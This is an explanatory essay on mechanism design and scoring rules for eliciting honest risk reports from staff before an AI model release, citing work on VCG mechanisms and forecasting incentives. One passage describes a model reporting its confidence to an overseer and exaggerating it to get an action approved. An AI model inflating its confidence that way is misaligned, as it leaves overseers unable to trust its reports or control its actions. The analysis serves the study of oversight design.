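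If Ben is truthful and Ann's true value is +40, reporting it makes the release certain, so she expects 40 from the release plus 10 for the average value to others, or 50. If she claims −20 instead, the release happens only half the time, and she expects 20 plus 20, or 40. If her true value is −20, she expects −10 + 20 = 10 from reporting it and −20 + 10 = −10 from claiming +40. Her payment towards Ben's amount is the same either way. Honesty is her best choice in general because her own value plus the average value to others equals the average total value, and the company's rule maximizes that total when she reports her true value.

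However, the mechanism is only Bayesian incentive compatible. If Ann learns that Ben has reported +40, the release is certain whatever she says, and falsely reporting −20 earns her 10 more than telling the truth. The mechanism also needs an agreed estimate of how staff values are distributed, which would be hard for an AI company to produce when staff disagree about how bad an incident would be.

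### Other truthful rules for a choice between two options

Adding up everyone's values equally is one of the rules that payments can make truthful. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) explains a theorem that Kevin Roberts published in 1979: with three or more options and no limits on how people may value them, the only such rules are affine maximizers. In these rules, the company multiplies each person's value by a fixed weight, adds a fixed bonus to some options if it wishes, and chooses the option with the highest score. It could count the researcher's loss twice, for example, or release only if the total exceeded 20.

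The theorem fails when there are only two options, as in a release decision. Marchant and Mishra (2014), in *Mechanism design with two alternatives in quasi-linear environments*, start from an earlier result that a rule for choosing between two options can be made truthful if and only if it is monotone. Under a monotone rule, a person who reports a higher value for releasing, relative to holding, never turns a release into a hold. The payments that make the rule truthful are based on the point at which a change in her reported value would switch the decision.

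Their counterexample to Roberts' theorem is a two-person rule that chooses release when the second person's relative value plus the cube of the first person's is at least zero. If the second person states −27, the first must state at least 3 to get a release, and pays 3. If the second states −64, the first must state at least 4. No pair of fixed weights can reproduce this rule, because the first person's influence grows with the strength of her feeling. Voting rules are also monotone, but they depend only on which option each person prefers and need no payments.

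Marchant and Mishra also characterize a large part of this wider class. They show that if each person can always bring about either result by stating a sufficiently extreme value, and her possible relative values form an unbroken range, then every truthful rule adds up individual scores. Each person's score rises with her own relative value. It may also depend on what the others state, but it never falls when one of them becomes more favourable to release. If values are unrestricted and an independence condition is added, the truthful rules are again the affine maximizers.

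A developer that thinks the ordinary charge for objecting is too high could use this freedom to cap it. Suppose it releases only if the total is positive and the head of security reports a value of at least −50. This rule is monotone, so payments can make it truthful, but she must be charged for using the veto. Otherwise, if she stood to lose 10, she would claim to lose 60 to block the release. The charge that makes her truthful is the others' total or 50, whichever is smaller. If the others' total is 70, she pays 50 instead of 70 to stop the release.

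### Laboratory tests

In experiments, people often fail to tell the truth even when it is their dominant strategy. Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, tested one version of the mechanism and found a larger failure of truth-telling than they had expected from earlier research, but left the reason open. *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* (Homma, Shen and colleagues, 2018) reports that these subjects were in groups of five or ten, knew their own values but not the others', and received only an explanation of the rule. Fewer than 10% of their bids were truthful.

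Mori and Kawagoe (2001) traced the problem to a weak incentive to tell the truth, since in any particular situation other statements do just as well. The product manager gets the same result from 31, 40 or 400, so she rarely learns from experience that 400 is a mistake. In their experiment, subjects made statements closer to the truth when they had experienced a variety of true values. Detailed payoff tables, which listed what each statement would earn, significantly increased the share who were truthful. Homma and colleagues give the figures as 16% without the tables and 47% with them, so about half the statements were still false even with the best explanation.

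The failures also have a strategic cause. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007) point out that many mechanisms with truthful dominant strategies have other equilibria, some of which lead to the wrong outcome. In the original example, suppose the product manager and the engineer both state 0 because each expects the other to do the same. The researcher's −60 then decides the outcome. Either of them would have to pay 60 to reverse it, which is more than the release is worth to either, so neither gains by changing their report. The company holds the release even though the true total is +10.

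Cason and colleagues (2006), in *Secure Implementation Experiments*, compared the pivotal mechanism, which has many equilibria, with a mechanism that has only one, in which everyone plays a dominant strategy. Telling the truth was a dominant strategy in both. Subjects worked in pairs, saw payoff tables, and chose dominant strategies significantly more often in the mechanism with one equilibrium. However, that mechanism set the level of a public good, and each person's benefit fell as the level moved away from her favourite. A choice between releasing and holding has no such range of levels.

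Homma and colleagues tested the pivotal mechanism under about the easiest conditions possible. Forty students at the Tokyo Institute of Technology played 20 rounds in changing pairs. A project cost 20, split equally, and was worth 9 to one member of each pair and 13 to the other. The students saw a table of what both members would earn from each combination of numbers they could choose, but never the rule itself. Those with the lower value chose a dominant strategy 74% of the time and those with the higher value 82%, and in at least 370 of 400 cases the pair undertook the project, as it should have. When other students instead offered contributions and got them back if the total fell short, they undertook it in 316 of 400 cases.

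These rates overstate how often people stated their exact value. The students chose whole numbers, so stating 8 was as good as stating 9 for the member whose project value was 9, and 12 was as good as 13 for the other. They chose the true 9 only 18% of the time and the true 13 only 40% of the time. The project produced a joint gain of 2. A statement of 9 left the partner with a charge of 1, which used up half the gain, and the more common statement of 8 raised the charge to 2, which used up all of it. Total earnings were higher with the voluntary contributions.

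The published version of *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* adds sessions in which the experimenters explained the rules instead of handing out tables. In these sessions, 15 of the 20 students with the higher value mostly settled on dominant strategies, compared with 14 of 20 in the sessions with tables. Explaining the rules instead of providing tables made little difference to this group, perhaps because the problem is already fairly simple with only two people who know each other's values. In the sessions with explained rules, the pivotal mechanism no longer led to significantly better decisions than voluntary contributions.

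Some departures may have been deliberate. A student with the lower value could state 10 or more at no cost to himself and save his partner from the charge, and several did so repeatedly. The experiment was not designed to identify motives, but the wish to save a partner money would probably be stronger among office colleagues than among anonymous students.

A release panel would be more like the groups of Attiyeh and colleagues than the pairs in Tokyo, since it would have several members who do not know one another's values. The truth rate in those groups was low, but Homma and colleagues also describe an experiment by Paul Healy in which the VCG mechanism was the most efficient of five ways of paying for a public good. His subjects were in groups of five, and each knew only her own preferences. But they were choosing an amount from a continuous range, so the result only indirectly supports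 using the mechanism for a yes-or-no release decision.

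## When one employee's evidence changes what the others want

The pivotal mechanism gives people reason to report honestly only under private values, meaning that what a decision is worth to each person doesn't depend on what others know. That is a reasonable assumption for bonuses and computing time but not for risk. If a red-teamer discovers that the model can help criminals break into hospital networks, a release becomes worth less to every colleague who cares about incidents, even those who haven't heard about her discovery. Values are then interdependent, and payments designed for private values can reward people for hiding what they know.

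### How the payments reward a lie

In the running example, three employees with no personal stake each value a release at 10 − 100p, where p is the pooled risk. Suppose each reports only whether she saw a worrying signal. The developer calculates p from the three reports, adds up the value of a release to each employee, and releases if the total is positive. It therefore holds the release back if at least two employees report a worrying signal.

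The pivotal charge is equivalent to two payments. Each participant receives the total value of the decision to the others and pays back a sum that depends only on the others' reports. Her own report can't change the repayment, so the repayment doesn't affect her incentives and we can leave it out for now.

Suppose Ann and one colleague have seen worrying signals and the third employee has not, so the true risk is 19.5%. If Ann tells the truth, the developer holds the release and she gets 0. If she reports a clean signal, the developer calculates a risk of 2.5% and releases. The release is really worth −9.5 to Ann, but the developer thinks it is worth +7.5 to each of her colleagues, so it pays her about 15. She therefore gains 5.5 by misreporting.

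| Colleagues who saw a worrying signal | Ann's payoff if she reports hers | Ann's payoff if she hides it | Gain from hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4 (release) | 26.9 (release) | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0 (hold) | 5.5 (release) | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0 (hold) | 0 (hold) | 0 |

If the others are truthful, hiding the signal never leaves Ann worse off, and on average it earns her 4.3. The developer uses her report to calculate what the release is worth to her colleagues, and then uses those values to calculate what it owes her. Under private values, she could not change what the release was worth to them.

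If all three employees hide their worries, the developer always receives three clean reports and releases at the prior risk of 5%, as if it had asked nobody. This is also an equilibrium, because an employee who reported a worry alone would not stop the release and would only reduce their own payment.

These employees have the same interests as each other and as the developer. Without payments, truthful reporting was an ex post equilibrium of the two-report rule, meaning that each employee did best by reporting truthfully if the others did, whatever evidence the others had. The payments gave them a reason to lie. A developer whose staff share its view of acceptable risk and have no stake in the release would do better without the payments.

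### Charges that depend only on colleagues' reports

When staff do have stakes, some payment may be necessary, and the developer can prevent Ann's lie by never letting her report set her own price. Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin developed this idea for auctions in a 2000 paper. In their generalized Vickrey auction, the winner pays what the object would be worth to her if she had seen the least favourable signal with which she could still have won. That price depends on the other bidders' reports but not on how favourable her own was.

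Suppose a product manager is one of the three employees, and a release would earn her a bonus worth 12. If exactly one colleague is worried, her report decides the outcome. A release is then worth 7.5 + 12 = 19.5 to her if her signal is clean and −9.5 + 12 = 2.5 if it is worrying, so without a charge she would always report a clean signal. If the developer charges her 10 for a release in this situation, she gains 9.5 from an honest clean report and would lose 7.5 by hiding a worrying signal. Any charge between 2.5 and 19.5 would make honest reporting her better option. When neither colleague is worried, or both are, her report doesn't affect the decision and she pays nothing.

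This method requires that a single number, on a scale from reassuring to alarming, can summarize an employee's evidence. It also requires single crossing, which here means that if evidence should change the decision from release to hold, it must also make release less attractive to the employee who reports it.

A sales engineer could violate this condition. Suppose the worrying signal is that the model is unusually good at writing attack software, which would also raise his commission from a release by 20. A release is worth 7.5 to him if he doesn't see the signal and −9.5 + 20 = 10.5 if he does. No charge can work, because it would have to be below 7.5 for him to accept a release when he doesn't see the signal and above 10.5 for him to accept a hold when he does.

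As with the two-report rule without payments, truthful reporting is not the only equilibrium, even when the conditions hold. Chung and Ely show that the generalized mechanism has many equilibria in auctions, many of them inefficient.

### Bets on what colleagues have seen

The signals in the running example are correlated because they all depend on whether the flaw exists. An employee who saw a worrying signal thinks there is a 27.8% chance that a given colleague saw one too, while an employee who saw nothing thinks the chance is 21.0%. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that a designer can use such differences to make people report honestly. The designer attaches a bet to each report, chosen so that it breaks even on average for anyone who makes that report truthfully and loses money on average for anyone who makes it falsely.

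The developer could use such a bet to cancel Ann's gain of 4.3 from hiding her signal. Suppose anyone who reports a clean signal wins 13.5 if a particular colleague also reports one, and loses 50.9 if that colleague reports a worrying signal. An employee whose signal really is clean would average 0.790 × 13.5 − 0.210 × 50.9, or about zero. If Ann falsely reported a clean signal, she would average 0.722 × 13.5 − 0.278 × 50.9, or about −4.4, which outweighs her gain of 4.3.

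In principle, this method can work with interdependent values and without single crossing, but its assumptions are hard to accept in a workplace. An honest employee with a clean signal has about a one-in-five chance of losing 50.9, five times what a trouble-free release is worth to her. She must be willing and able to pay that much, and not mind the risk. The losses also grow quickly as the correlation weakens. If a flaw raised the chance of a worrying signal from 20% to only 30%, instead of to 70%, cancelling the same gain of 4.3 would take a possible loss of about 1,200.

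The developer must also know how often signals of each kind occur together, and the employees must agree with its figures. Few companies could supply those figures for a new type of model. The bets also make honest reporting the best choice only on average. If Ann learns that her colleague will report a clean signal, she can hide her own signal and collect 13.5 for certain, on top of what she gained from hiding it before.

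The payments can be smaller when each person's evidence matters less. McLean and Postlewaite, in *Informational size and two-stage mechanisms*, call people informationally small when, roughly, one person's report is unlikely to change the estimate much once the others have reported. In an earlier paper they showed that small modifications to VCG payments then restore honesty. Three examiners are not small in this sense, since each has about a 33% chance of deciding the outcome. With ten examiners of the same quality who work independently, the developer should hold the release if five or more are worried, and each examiner's chance of deciding the outcome falls to about 7%. If all ten rely on one specialist's test, the specialist has as much influence as before.

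McLean and Postlewaite's newer mechanism has two stages. The organizer first elicits the evidence that affects everyone and shares it with all participants. Once it is public, nobody's report can change what the others think a release is worth, so values are private and a standard VCG mechanism can handle the remaining differences in the second stage. For a developer, this would mean settling the pooled risk estimate and sharing it with participants before asking anyone how a release would affect their bonus or project. The small payments still have to keep people honest in the first stage, when a product manager already knows what she stands to gain.

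### Paying after the results are known

All of these payments depend only on reports. Ann profited from her lie because the developer paid her what it believed the release was worth to her colleagues. The developer could instead wait and pay her what the release turned out to be worth to them.

*Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Mezzetti, 2004) shows that an efficient mechanism is possible if payments wait until participants have observed their own payoffs. Participants first report their evidence, and the organizer makes the decision. After participants observe and report their payoffs, each receives a payment equal to the sum of the others' reported payoffs.

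In the running example, Ann's two colleagues each gain 10 from a release without an incident and lose 90 if there is one, so she receives 20 if there is no incident and pays 180 if there is. If she hides her signal when one colleague is also worried, the release is worth −9.5 to her on average, and the payment to her averages −18.9. Her total is −28.4, compared with 0 for telling the truth. When neither colleague is worried, the release goes ahead either way, and hiding her signal no longer raises the payment to her. When both are worried, the developer holds back the release either way. Telling the truth is now an ex post equilibrium, provided people report their payoffs honestly afterwards.

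The mechanism does not reward that later honesty. Ann's report of her own payoff determines what her colleagues receive but does not affect what she receives. She therefore has no incentive either to tell the truth or to lie, and a small favour or grudge would be enough to decide which she does. After an incident, each employee could save each colleague 100 by reporting a gain of 10 instead of a loss of 90. If all three did this, each would receive 20 instead of paying 180.

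*A strict ex-post incentive compatible mechanism for interdependent valuations* modifies the later stage so that people do strictly better by reporting their payoffs truthfully. However, the modified mechanism no longer satisfies subgame perfection, the requirement that each person's plan remain her best choice even after someone has departed from theirs. If somebody lies about the evidence at the start, a developer most needs the others to be truthful later, but they may no longer have a reason to be.

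*Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Nath, Zoeter and colleagues, 2015) made a first attempt at a strict mechanism for decisions that recur as the participants' information changes. This is closer to the situation of a company that releases a new version every few months. However, the mechanism assumes that each participant's information evolves independently of the others', which is not true of employees who examine the same model for the same flaw.

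### What reports alone cannot achieve

Economists have shown that, in most realistic cases, no formula based on reports alone can both get honest assessments from staff and lead to the best decision. This is the reason to wait for results. The difficulty arises when employees have both private evidence and a private stake in the outcome, as a release decision can show.

Suppose that an engineer's two colleagues have reported their evidence and have no stakes. The engineer could be in either of these positions, and only she knows which:

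- Her evidence puts the pooled risk at 5% and she has no stake. A release is worth +5 to her and +5 to each colleague, for a total of +15.
- Her evidence puts the pooled risk at 15%, but a release would get her a promotion worth 11. A release is worth +6 to her and −5 to each colleague, for a total of −4.

The developer should release in the 5% case and hold in the 15% case. Once the colleagues' reports are in, a payment scheme based on reports can only set the price of a release relative to a hold. If that price is low enough for the engineer to accept a release at 5%, she will also want one at 15%, where a release is worth more to her, and she will report whatever gets it.

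In *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) give a general condition, which they call congruence, that must hold for an efficient mechanism to exist. The rate at which one piece of information offsets another must be the same for the individual as for the whole group. In this example, an extra percentage point of risk cancels one unit of personal gain for the engineer but three units for the group of three, so the condition fails.

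Their result concerns mechanisms that always choose the option with the highest total value. It assumes transferable utility and signals that are independent across people, and it holds even under the weaker Bayesian standard, where telling the truth need only be best on average. If each person's signal has several dimensions, such as evidence and a stake, congruence can hold only if values are private or satisfy a particular kind of symmetry. These cases are nongeneric, meaning almost any small change to people's values would destroy them. If each person's signal has one dimension, congruence reduces to a monotonicity condition, which is why Dasgupta and Maskin's method can work. The result also doesn't rule out Crémer and McLean's bets, because they depend on signals being correlated.

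Settling for a good decision rule instead of the efficient one doesn't help a developer if honest reporting must be each employee's best choice whatever evidence the others hold. *The Limits of ex post Implementation* (Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues, 2006) proves that with multidimensional signals, interdependent values and transferable utility, the only deterministic rules that can meet this standard in generic cases are constant, meaning the developer would have to make the same choice whatever its staff reported. Correlated signals don't help either, because the standard rules out bets that are fair only on average.

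Under private values, more rules are truthful when there are only two options. But the engineer's case suggests that with interdependent values, the impossibility already arises with two options. Even the simple rule "release if the risk is below 10%" would require the developer to tell the engineer's two positions apart.

The result is generic, so it allows exceptions, and some of them are useful. Jehiel and colleagues derive it by showing that any rule that responds to reports requires certain rates of substitution to be the same for all participants. These rates can be the same in the running example. Suppose everyone counts an incident as −90, but the three employees have private stakes of +11, −4 and 0. The developer could add all three stakes to the shared value of the release, counted once, and release if 10 − 100p + 7 is positive. If it releases, it pays each employee the sum of the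 other two employees' stakes. The employee with a stake of +11 then gets 11 + 10 − 100p − 4, the one with −4 gets −4 + 10 − 100p + 11, and the third gets 0 + 10 − 100p + 7. All three amounts equal 17 − 100p, so the employees now want the same thing and have no reason to lie about their evidence or their stakes.

To get this honesty, the developer has to accept a different bar for release. It will now release at any risk below 17%, because the rule lets personal gains offset risk. The arrangement also fails if the evidence has several parts that people weigh differently. A security engineer may care most about theft of the model, and a support manager about failures that affect customers. A red-teamer's findings on both would then change their values in different proportions.

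The developer can also avoid the theorem's result when the evidence is coarse. The proof relies on values that change smoothly with the signals, but in the running example the pooled risk jumps from 2.5% to 19.5% when a second person is worried. Suppose the developer uses the two-report rule and charges an employee 5 for a release whenever exactly one colleague is worried. Anyone with a stake between about −2 and +14 will then report truthfully, and the developer doesn't need to know the stake. The signals themselves must be coarse, as with a test that the model either passes or fails. If the developer asks for a yes or no about evidence that varies continuously, people near the cut-off will still misreport.

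Later work also found mechanisms that work for selling private goods, where a losing bidder doesn't care who else gets the object. The theorem covers only generic cases, and this isn't one of them. A release affects everyone, so this exception is of little use here.

### Using data from after the decision

Mezzetti's mechanism avoids these limits by using information that appears after the decision, but participants must report that information. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues, 2024) gets this information from data instead. In its setting, people have private information about their own preferences and about a state of the world that affects everyone. The paper shows that when this private information is multidimensional, mechanisms based only on participants' messages cannot achieve efficient outcomes, even under favourable conditions.

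The mechanism then adds an estimator, a measurement of the common state that becomes available after the decision. In online advertising, for example, clicks are evidence of how relevant an advertisement was. The mechanism uses everyone's reports to make the decision, then calculates each person's payment from the others' stated preferences and the estimated state. A person's claims about the state can still affect the decision, but they no longer affect the values used to calculate her payment.

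The developer can separate the engineer's two positions by paying her 20 after a release without an incident and charging her 180 after one with an incident. As in Mezzetti's version, the payment depends on what happens after the release, but the developer doesn't have to ask her colleagues how they fared. At a risk of 5%, she expects to gain 5 from the release and 10 from the payment, so she wants the release. At 15%, she expects to gain 6 from the release but lose 10 on the payment, so she prefers a hold despite the promotion.

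Bergemann and colleagues prove that the mechanism is exactly efficient when the data fully reveal the state. The equilibrium is a posterior one, meaning that nobody would want to change her report after learning what the others had reported. The mechanism is also exactly efficient with a noisy estimate, provided the estimate is unbiased (right on average) and people's values are linear in it. If the estimator is only consistent (approaching the truth as data accumulate), the mechanism is approximately efficient and gets closer to full efficiency as the estimator improves.

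The running example meets the linearity condition because a release is worth 10 without a flaw and −90 with one. Suppose the developer settles the payments after six months, when only 60% of flaws have caused an incident. Treating six months without an incident as proof of safety would understate the risk. The developer can correct for this by dividing the loss of 100 by 0.6, which gives about 167 per colleague. The payments are then right on average, but an employee would owe about 313 after an incident instead of 180. Settling later would reduce that amount.

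Without the correction, honest reporting is still the best strategy in the running example if the bias is moderate. When Ann and one colleague are worried, Ann would gain by hiding her signal only if fewer than 27% of flaws came to light before settlement. The share could easily be lower for a rare or slow-moving harm, such as the misuse of a stolen model years later.

Participants must also be unable to influence the data. After a release, each employee would be 200 better off if the records showed no incident. If the people who investigate and classify incidents are among those paid, they have a strong reason to record a serious incident as minor. An outsider would therefore have to decide what counts as an incident.

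A developer that holds the model usually doesn't learn whether a release would have gone wrong, but it can still work out what to pay employees. In the running example, a hold is worth 0 to everyone whether or not the flaw exists, so the developer needs no data after a hold to calculate what it owes. If the value of a hold does depend on the flaw, the developer can pay nothing after a hold. After a release, it can pay each person what the release was worth to the others minus what a hold would have been worth to those others. If the release reveals whether the flaw exists, the developer can calculate both values. Under this rule, an employee choosing what to report still compares the options correctly.

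The missing data matter more for the repayment set aside earlier, which keeps the developer from paying out large sums on every successful release. In the pivotal version, each person pays back what the others could have expected without her evidence. Suppose again that Ann and one colleague are worried. Without Ann's signal, her two colleagues' signals put the risk at 6.5%, which makes a release worth about 3.5 to each of them. Ann's warning stops the release, and she has to pay 7.1. She is still better off than if she had lied or stayed out, but her colleagues would see her fined for stopping a dangerous launch, with no incident to prove her right. The repayment cannot depend on what she reports, so the developer could not waive it for worried employees without also waiving it for those who report a clean signal.

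## Paying for accurate forecasts when the forecast decides the release

A developer that waits for results before it pays can reward each employee for the accuracy of her forecast, which is simpler than rewarding her for her effect on her colleagues. Under a proper scoring rule, she maximizes her expected payment by reporting the probability she actually believes, as long as nothing else depends on her report. A release decision usually breaks that condition, because the developer never learns whether the forecast was right if it holds the model back, and because the forecaster may gain or lose from the decision.

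### The Brier score

The best-known proper scoring rule is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for weather forecasts. Let r be the reported probability of a serious incident, and let x be 1 if an incident happens and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty is (r − x)². For a report of 20%, the penalty is 0.04 if there is no incident and 0.64 if there is one.

If the forecaster's true probability is p, her expected penalty is

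p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

She can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when she reports p. In the running example, an employee who has seen a worrying signal puts the risk at about 16%. If she reports 2% instead, she adds 0.14², or about 0.02, to her expected penalty. If the developer multiplies the score by $100,000, that lie costs her about $2,000 on average. Misstating the risk by one percentage point costs her only $10.

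There are many other proper scoring rules, such as the logarithmic score, which pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that the classic results all assume risk neutrality, meaning that the forecaster cares only about her average payment.

### When a hold leaves nothing to score

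Suppose the developer releases a model only if one employee's risk forecast is below 10%, and charges her the Brier penalty only after a release. If she believes the risk is 8% and reports it honestly, the developer releases the model and her expected penalty is 0.08 × 0.92, or about 0.074. If she reports 11%, the developer holds the model and she pays nothing.

Paying a reward instead reverses the problem. Suppose she receives 1 minus the squared error after a release and nothing after a hold. If she believes the risk is 15%, reporting it truthfully leads to a hold and earns her nothing, while reporting 9% gets the model released and earns her about 0.87 on average.

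When the choice is between releasing and holding, the developer can fix this by paying a flat 0.91 after a hold. That is what someone who puts the risk at exactly 10% expects from an honest forecast followed by a release (1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91). An employee who believes the risk is 8% expects 0.93 from an honest forecast and a release, so they prefer a release to a hold. An employee who believes it is 15% expects 0.87 from reporting 9% and getting a release, but receives 0.91 if they report honestly and the developer holds. The same comparison favours honesty at every other level of risk.

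However, forecasts of 11% and 70% both earn 0.91, so she has no reason to work out how far above the bar the risk is. The developer may need that figure to plan repairs or to combine it with other people's forecasts. The fix also works only if a hold has a known value. A developer choosing between a full launch and a restricted one faces two uncertain outcomes and will observe only one.

In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm studied a decision-maker who always takes the option that looks best according to one expert's forecasts. Their main result, as restated in *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson 2024), is that no symmetric scoring rule can then guarantee honest forecasts that lead to the best option. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so it rewards an accurate prediction of disaster as much as an accurate prediction of success. The result doesn't apply to the flat payment of 0.91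 because the developer calculates that payment from its own view of how bad an incident would be.

Their numerical example applies to the two launches. Suppose the full launch has a 50% chance of success and the restricted launch 25%, and the forecaster receives the logarithmic score. If she is honest, the developer chooses the full launch and her score averages −0.69. If she claims the full launch has only a 20% chance, the developer chooses the restricted one, and her honest forecast for that launch averages −0.56. She gains by steering the developer to the worse option because its failure is easier to predict, and nobody tests her false claim about the full launch.

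In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) show how to get honest forecasts for every option, provided the developer gives each option some chance of being chosen. The developer picks an option at random, usually with most of the probability on the one it favours, and divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the option picked. If an option with a 1% chance is picked, for example, the score is multiplied by 100. This makes the forecaster's average score the same as if the developer had tried every option. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare evenly only if he might mark any question and the less likely ones count for proportionally more.

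Suppose the developer releases with probability 1% when the forecast is above the bar. An employee who reports 15% then receives nothing unless the developer releases, in which case she receives 97.75 points if no incident follows and 27.75 if one does. Her average is 0.87 points, slightly more than she would get by reporting 9%. But if each point is worth $100,000, the developer will occasionally owe her almost $10 million.

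The developer must also sometimes release a model that it judges unsafe. In the running example, the average loss from this is only about 0.03 per decision, because the developer seldom wants to hold and overrides the hold only 1% of the time. But a random draw could release a model with a 69% chance of a serious incident. As Hudson notes, people often can't commit to a sufficiently bad action. If staff expect the developer to ignore the draw, the incentive disappears. Cutting the chance of an override to 0.1% makes such a release rarer but multiplies the score by a thousand.

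*Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists several later fixes, including using proxy outcomes and outcomes that appear before the decision. A developer could ask staff for the probability that an outside red team will find a particular flaw within two weeks, and score the answers whether or not it releases the model. This seems much more practical than random releases, but the forecasts are useful only to the extent that the red team's findings are informative about real incidents.

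### When the forecaster gains from a release

Suppose the developer will eventually learn whether the model has the flaw even if it holds the release. A product manager who would earn a $20,000 bonus from a release can still profit from a false forecast. With a weight of $100,000 on the Brier score, moving her forecast from 15% to just under 10% costs her $250 on average. With the bonus, she would gain by reporting just under 10% at any true risk up to about 55%.

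Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, proposed paying the forecaster a proper score minus whatever she gains from the option the developer chooses. Here the developer would deduct $20,000 after a release, which cancels her bonus and leaves only the accuracy payment. Boutilier proved that every payment formula that makes honesty optimal for an expert with a stake in the decision has this form.

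For a cash bonus, the developer could get the same result by cancelling the bonus. The rule is more useful for a stake that the developer can't remove but can value in money, such as a likely promotion. The developer doesn't have to announce its bar beforehand, only promise to deduct her stake in whichever decision it makes. If it also expects to learn nothing after a hold, it can instead add $20,000 to the flat payment for a hold.

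But the forecaster may prefer to stay silent and hope that the developer releases the model anyway. To make participation attractive whatever she expects, the developer may have to pay her as much as her whole stake. Boutilier notes that an employer can avoid some of this cost by making forecasts part of the job. When several experts revise a forecast in turn, he sees no general way to avoid a subsidy that grows in proportion to their number.

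The developer will usually know the stake only roughly. Boutilier showed that if the developer knows a range for each stake and always deducts the same point in the range, such as the midpoint, the forecaster can't gain more than the width of the range by misreporting. Choosing points inconsistently can double that limit.

Suppose the product manager's stake is between $15,000 and $25,000 and the developer deducts $20,000, leaving her with a stake of at most $5,000. If the weight on the Brier score is $2 million, misstating the risk by five percentage points lowers her expected pay by $2 million × 0.05², or $5,000. She might therefore get a model with a 14% risk released, but not one with a 16% risk. The developer loses at most 5 in the running example's units from this mistake, because releasing and holding are almost equally good near the bar. Boutilier suggests concentrating the penalties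 for misreporting around the bar, where a false forecast can change the decision.

### A higher bar that allows for exaggeration

Some stakes cannot be deducted. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, keep the stake and the scoring rule unchanged and adjust the threshold for approval. They mainly have in mind AI systems in which a model reports its confidence that an action will succeed and an overseer decides whether to let it proceed. The same calculation applies to an employee who wants a release.

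It is easier here to work with the chance of no incident, which must be at least 90% in the running example. Let c be the employee's true confidence that there will be no incident, r her report, S her stake in a release and W the weight on accuracy. Exaggerating costs her W(r − c)² on average and gains her S if it gets the model released. The developer finds the report at which someone whose confidence is exactly 90% would spend her whole stake on exaggeration. Lovén and Tarkoma call this the reserve report:

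reserve = 0.9 + √(S/W)

If the stake is 0.25% of the weight, its square root is 0.05 and the developer sets the bar at 95%. An employee who is 92% confident reports 95%, because the bonus is worth more than the penalty. At 89%, the penalty for exaggerating by six points would be 0.36% of the weight, which is more than the stake, so she reports truthfully and accepts a hold. At 97%, she reports truthfully and gets the release. The developer therefore releases exactly when her true confidence is above 90%, even though many of the reports are false.

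Lovén and Tarkoma prove that this conflict is unavoidable when the developer can adjust only the approval rule. If the chance of approval rose in a straight line with the report, everyone would exaggerate by the same amount under the Brier score, except near the ends of the scale. The developer could subtract that amount to recover their beliefs, but under this rule it would release some models below 90% and hold back some above 90%. Every rule that sorts the models perfectly makes people whose beliefs fall between 90% and the reserve give the same inflated report.

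The chance of approval can rise gradually with confidence instead of jumping at a cut-off, as long as it rises steeply enough and reaches 100% at the reserve. With a reserve of 95%, a straight-line increase must add at least 40 percentage points of approval for each additional percentage point of confidence. A slightly shallower slope does little harm.

The developer needs to know the stake, but not how common each level of confidence is. Suppose it sets the bar at 95%, assuming a stake of $20,000 and a weight of $8 million, but the stake is really $45,000. The employee will exaggerate by up to 7.5 points, so the developer will release models with a 12.5% risk. Employees with different stakes also need different bars.

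The sums involved are a more serious obstacle. Nobody can report more than 100%, so exaggerating from 90% can cost at most 0.1², or 1%, of the weight. The stake can't exceed that, so a stake of $20,000 requires a weight of at least $2 million. At that minimum, the developer would have to require a report of 100%. Lowering the required report to 95% raises the minimum weight to $8 million, and an employee who reported 95% would owe about $7.2 million if an incident followed.

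A stricter standard requires a much larger weight. If the developer requires a 99% chance of no incident, the weight must be at least 10,000 times the stake, or $200 million for the same bonus. The method is more plausible for small stakes, since a $200 stake with a 95% standard requires a weight of $80,000.

If the stake exceeds the limit, the developer can still separate safe models from unsafe ones by approving only some of the reports that claim certainty. With a stake of $20,000 and a weight of $1 million, it would approve half of them. Staff who were more than 90% confident that a model was safe would claim certainty, and the rest would report honestly, but the developer would hold back half the models it wanted to release.

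Lovén and Tarkoma's formula applies the accuracy penalty to every report, including those that lead to a hold, so the developer needs an outcome to score even when it doesn't release. The design would fail if the developer collected the penalty only after a release. At a weight of $8 million, even a risk of 0.3%, the lowest in the running example, carries an expected penalty of about $24,000. The employee would rather understate her confidence to get a hold, even though she would give up the $20,000 bonus.

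They also show that charging the employee her full stake whenever the developer approves a release would make her reports truthful but wouldn't improve the decisions. Truthful reports are worth paying for if somebody else will use the numbers. Averaging several employees' forecasts doesn't remove an exaggeration they all share, so the higher bar suits a single assessor who has already seen all the evidence.

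### Paying the adviser a share of the result

A developer can also tie an adviser's pay to the developer's own payoff. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied an expert who recommends an option and predicts its outcome. The decision-maker always takes the recommended option and observes only that option's outcome. The expert's only stake is his pay, and the payment formula must give him no reason to mislead, whatever he believes about the options.

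Under these conditions, they prove that, apart from degenerate cases, the expert's pay must be a straight-line function of the decision-maker's payoff and must never fall as that payoff rises. The expert therefore receives or buys a share of the result. If the decision-maker offers further shares at rising prices, the expert buys until the next one costs more than he expects it to earn. His purchases reveal the average payoff he expects, but no payment can also give him a strict incentive to be honest about other details, such as which kind of incident is most likely.

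Rewarding the expert for predicting those details would distort his recommendation. Suppose the best option has ten equally likely outcomes and another option always leads to the same bad one. An expert paid according to the Brier score would recommend the bad option, because he can predict its result perfectly.

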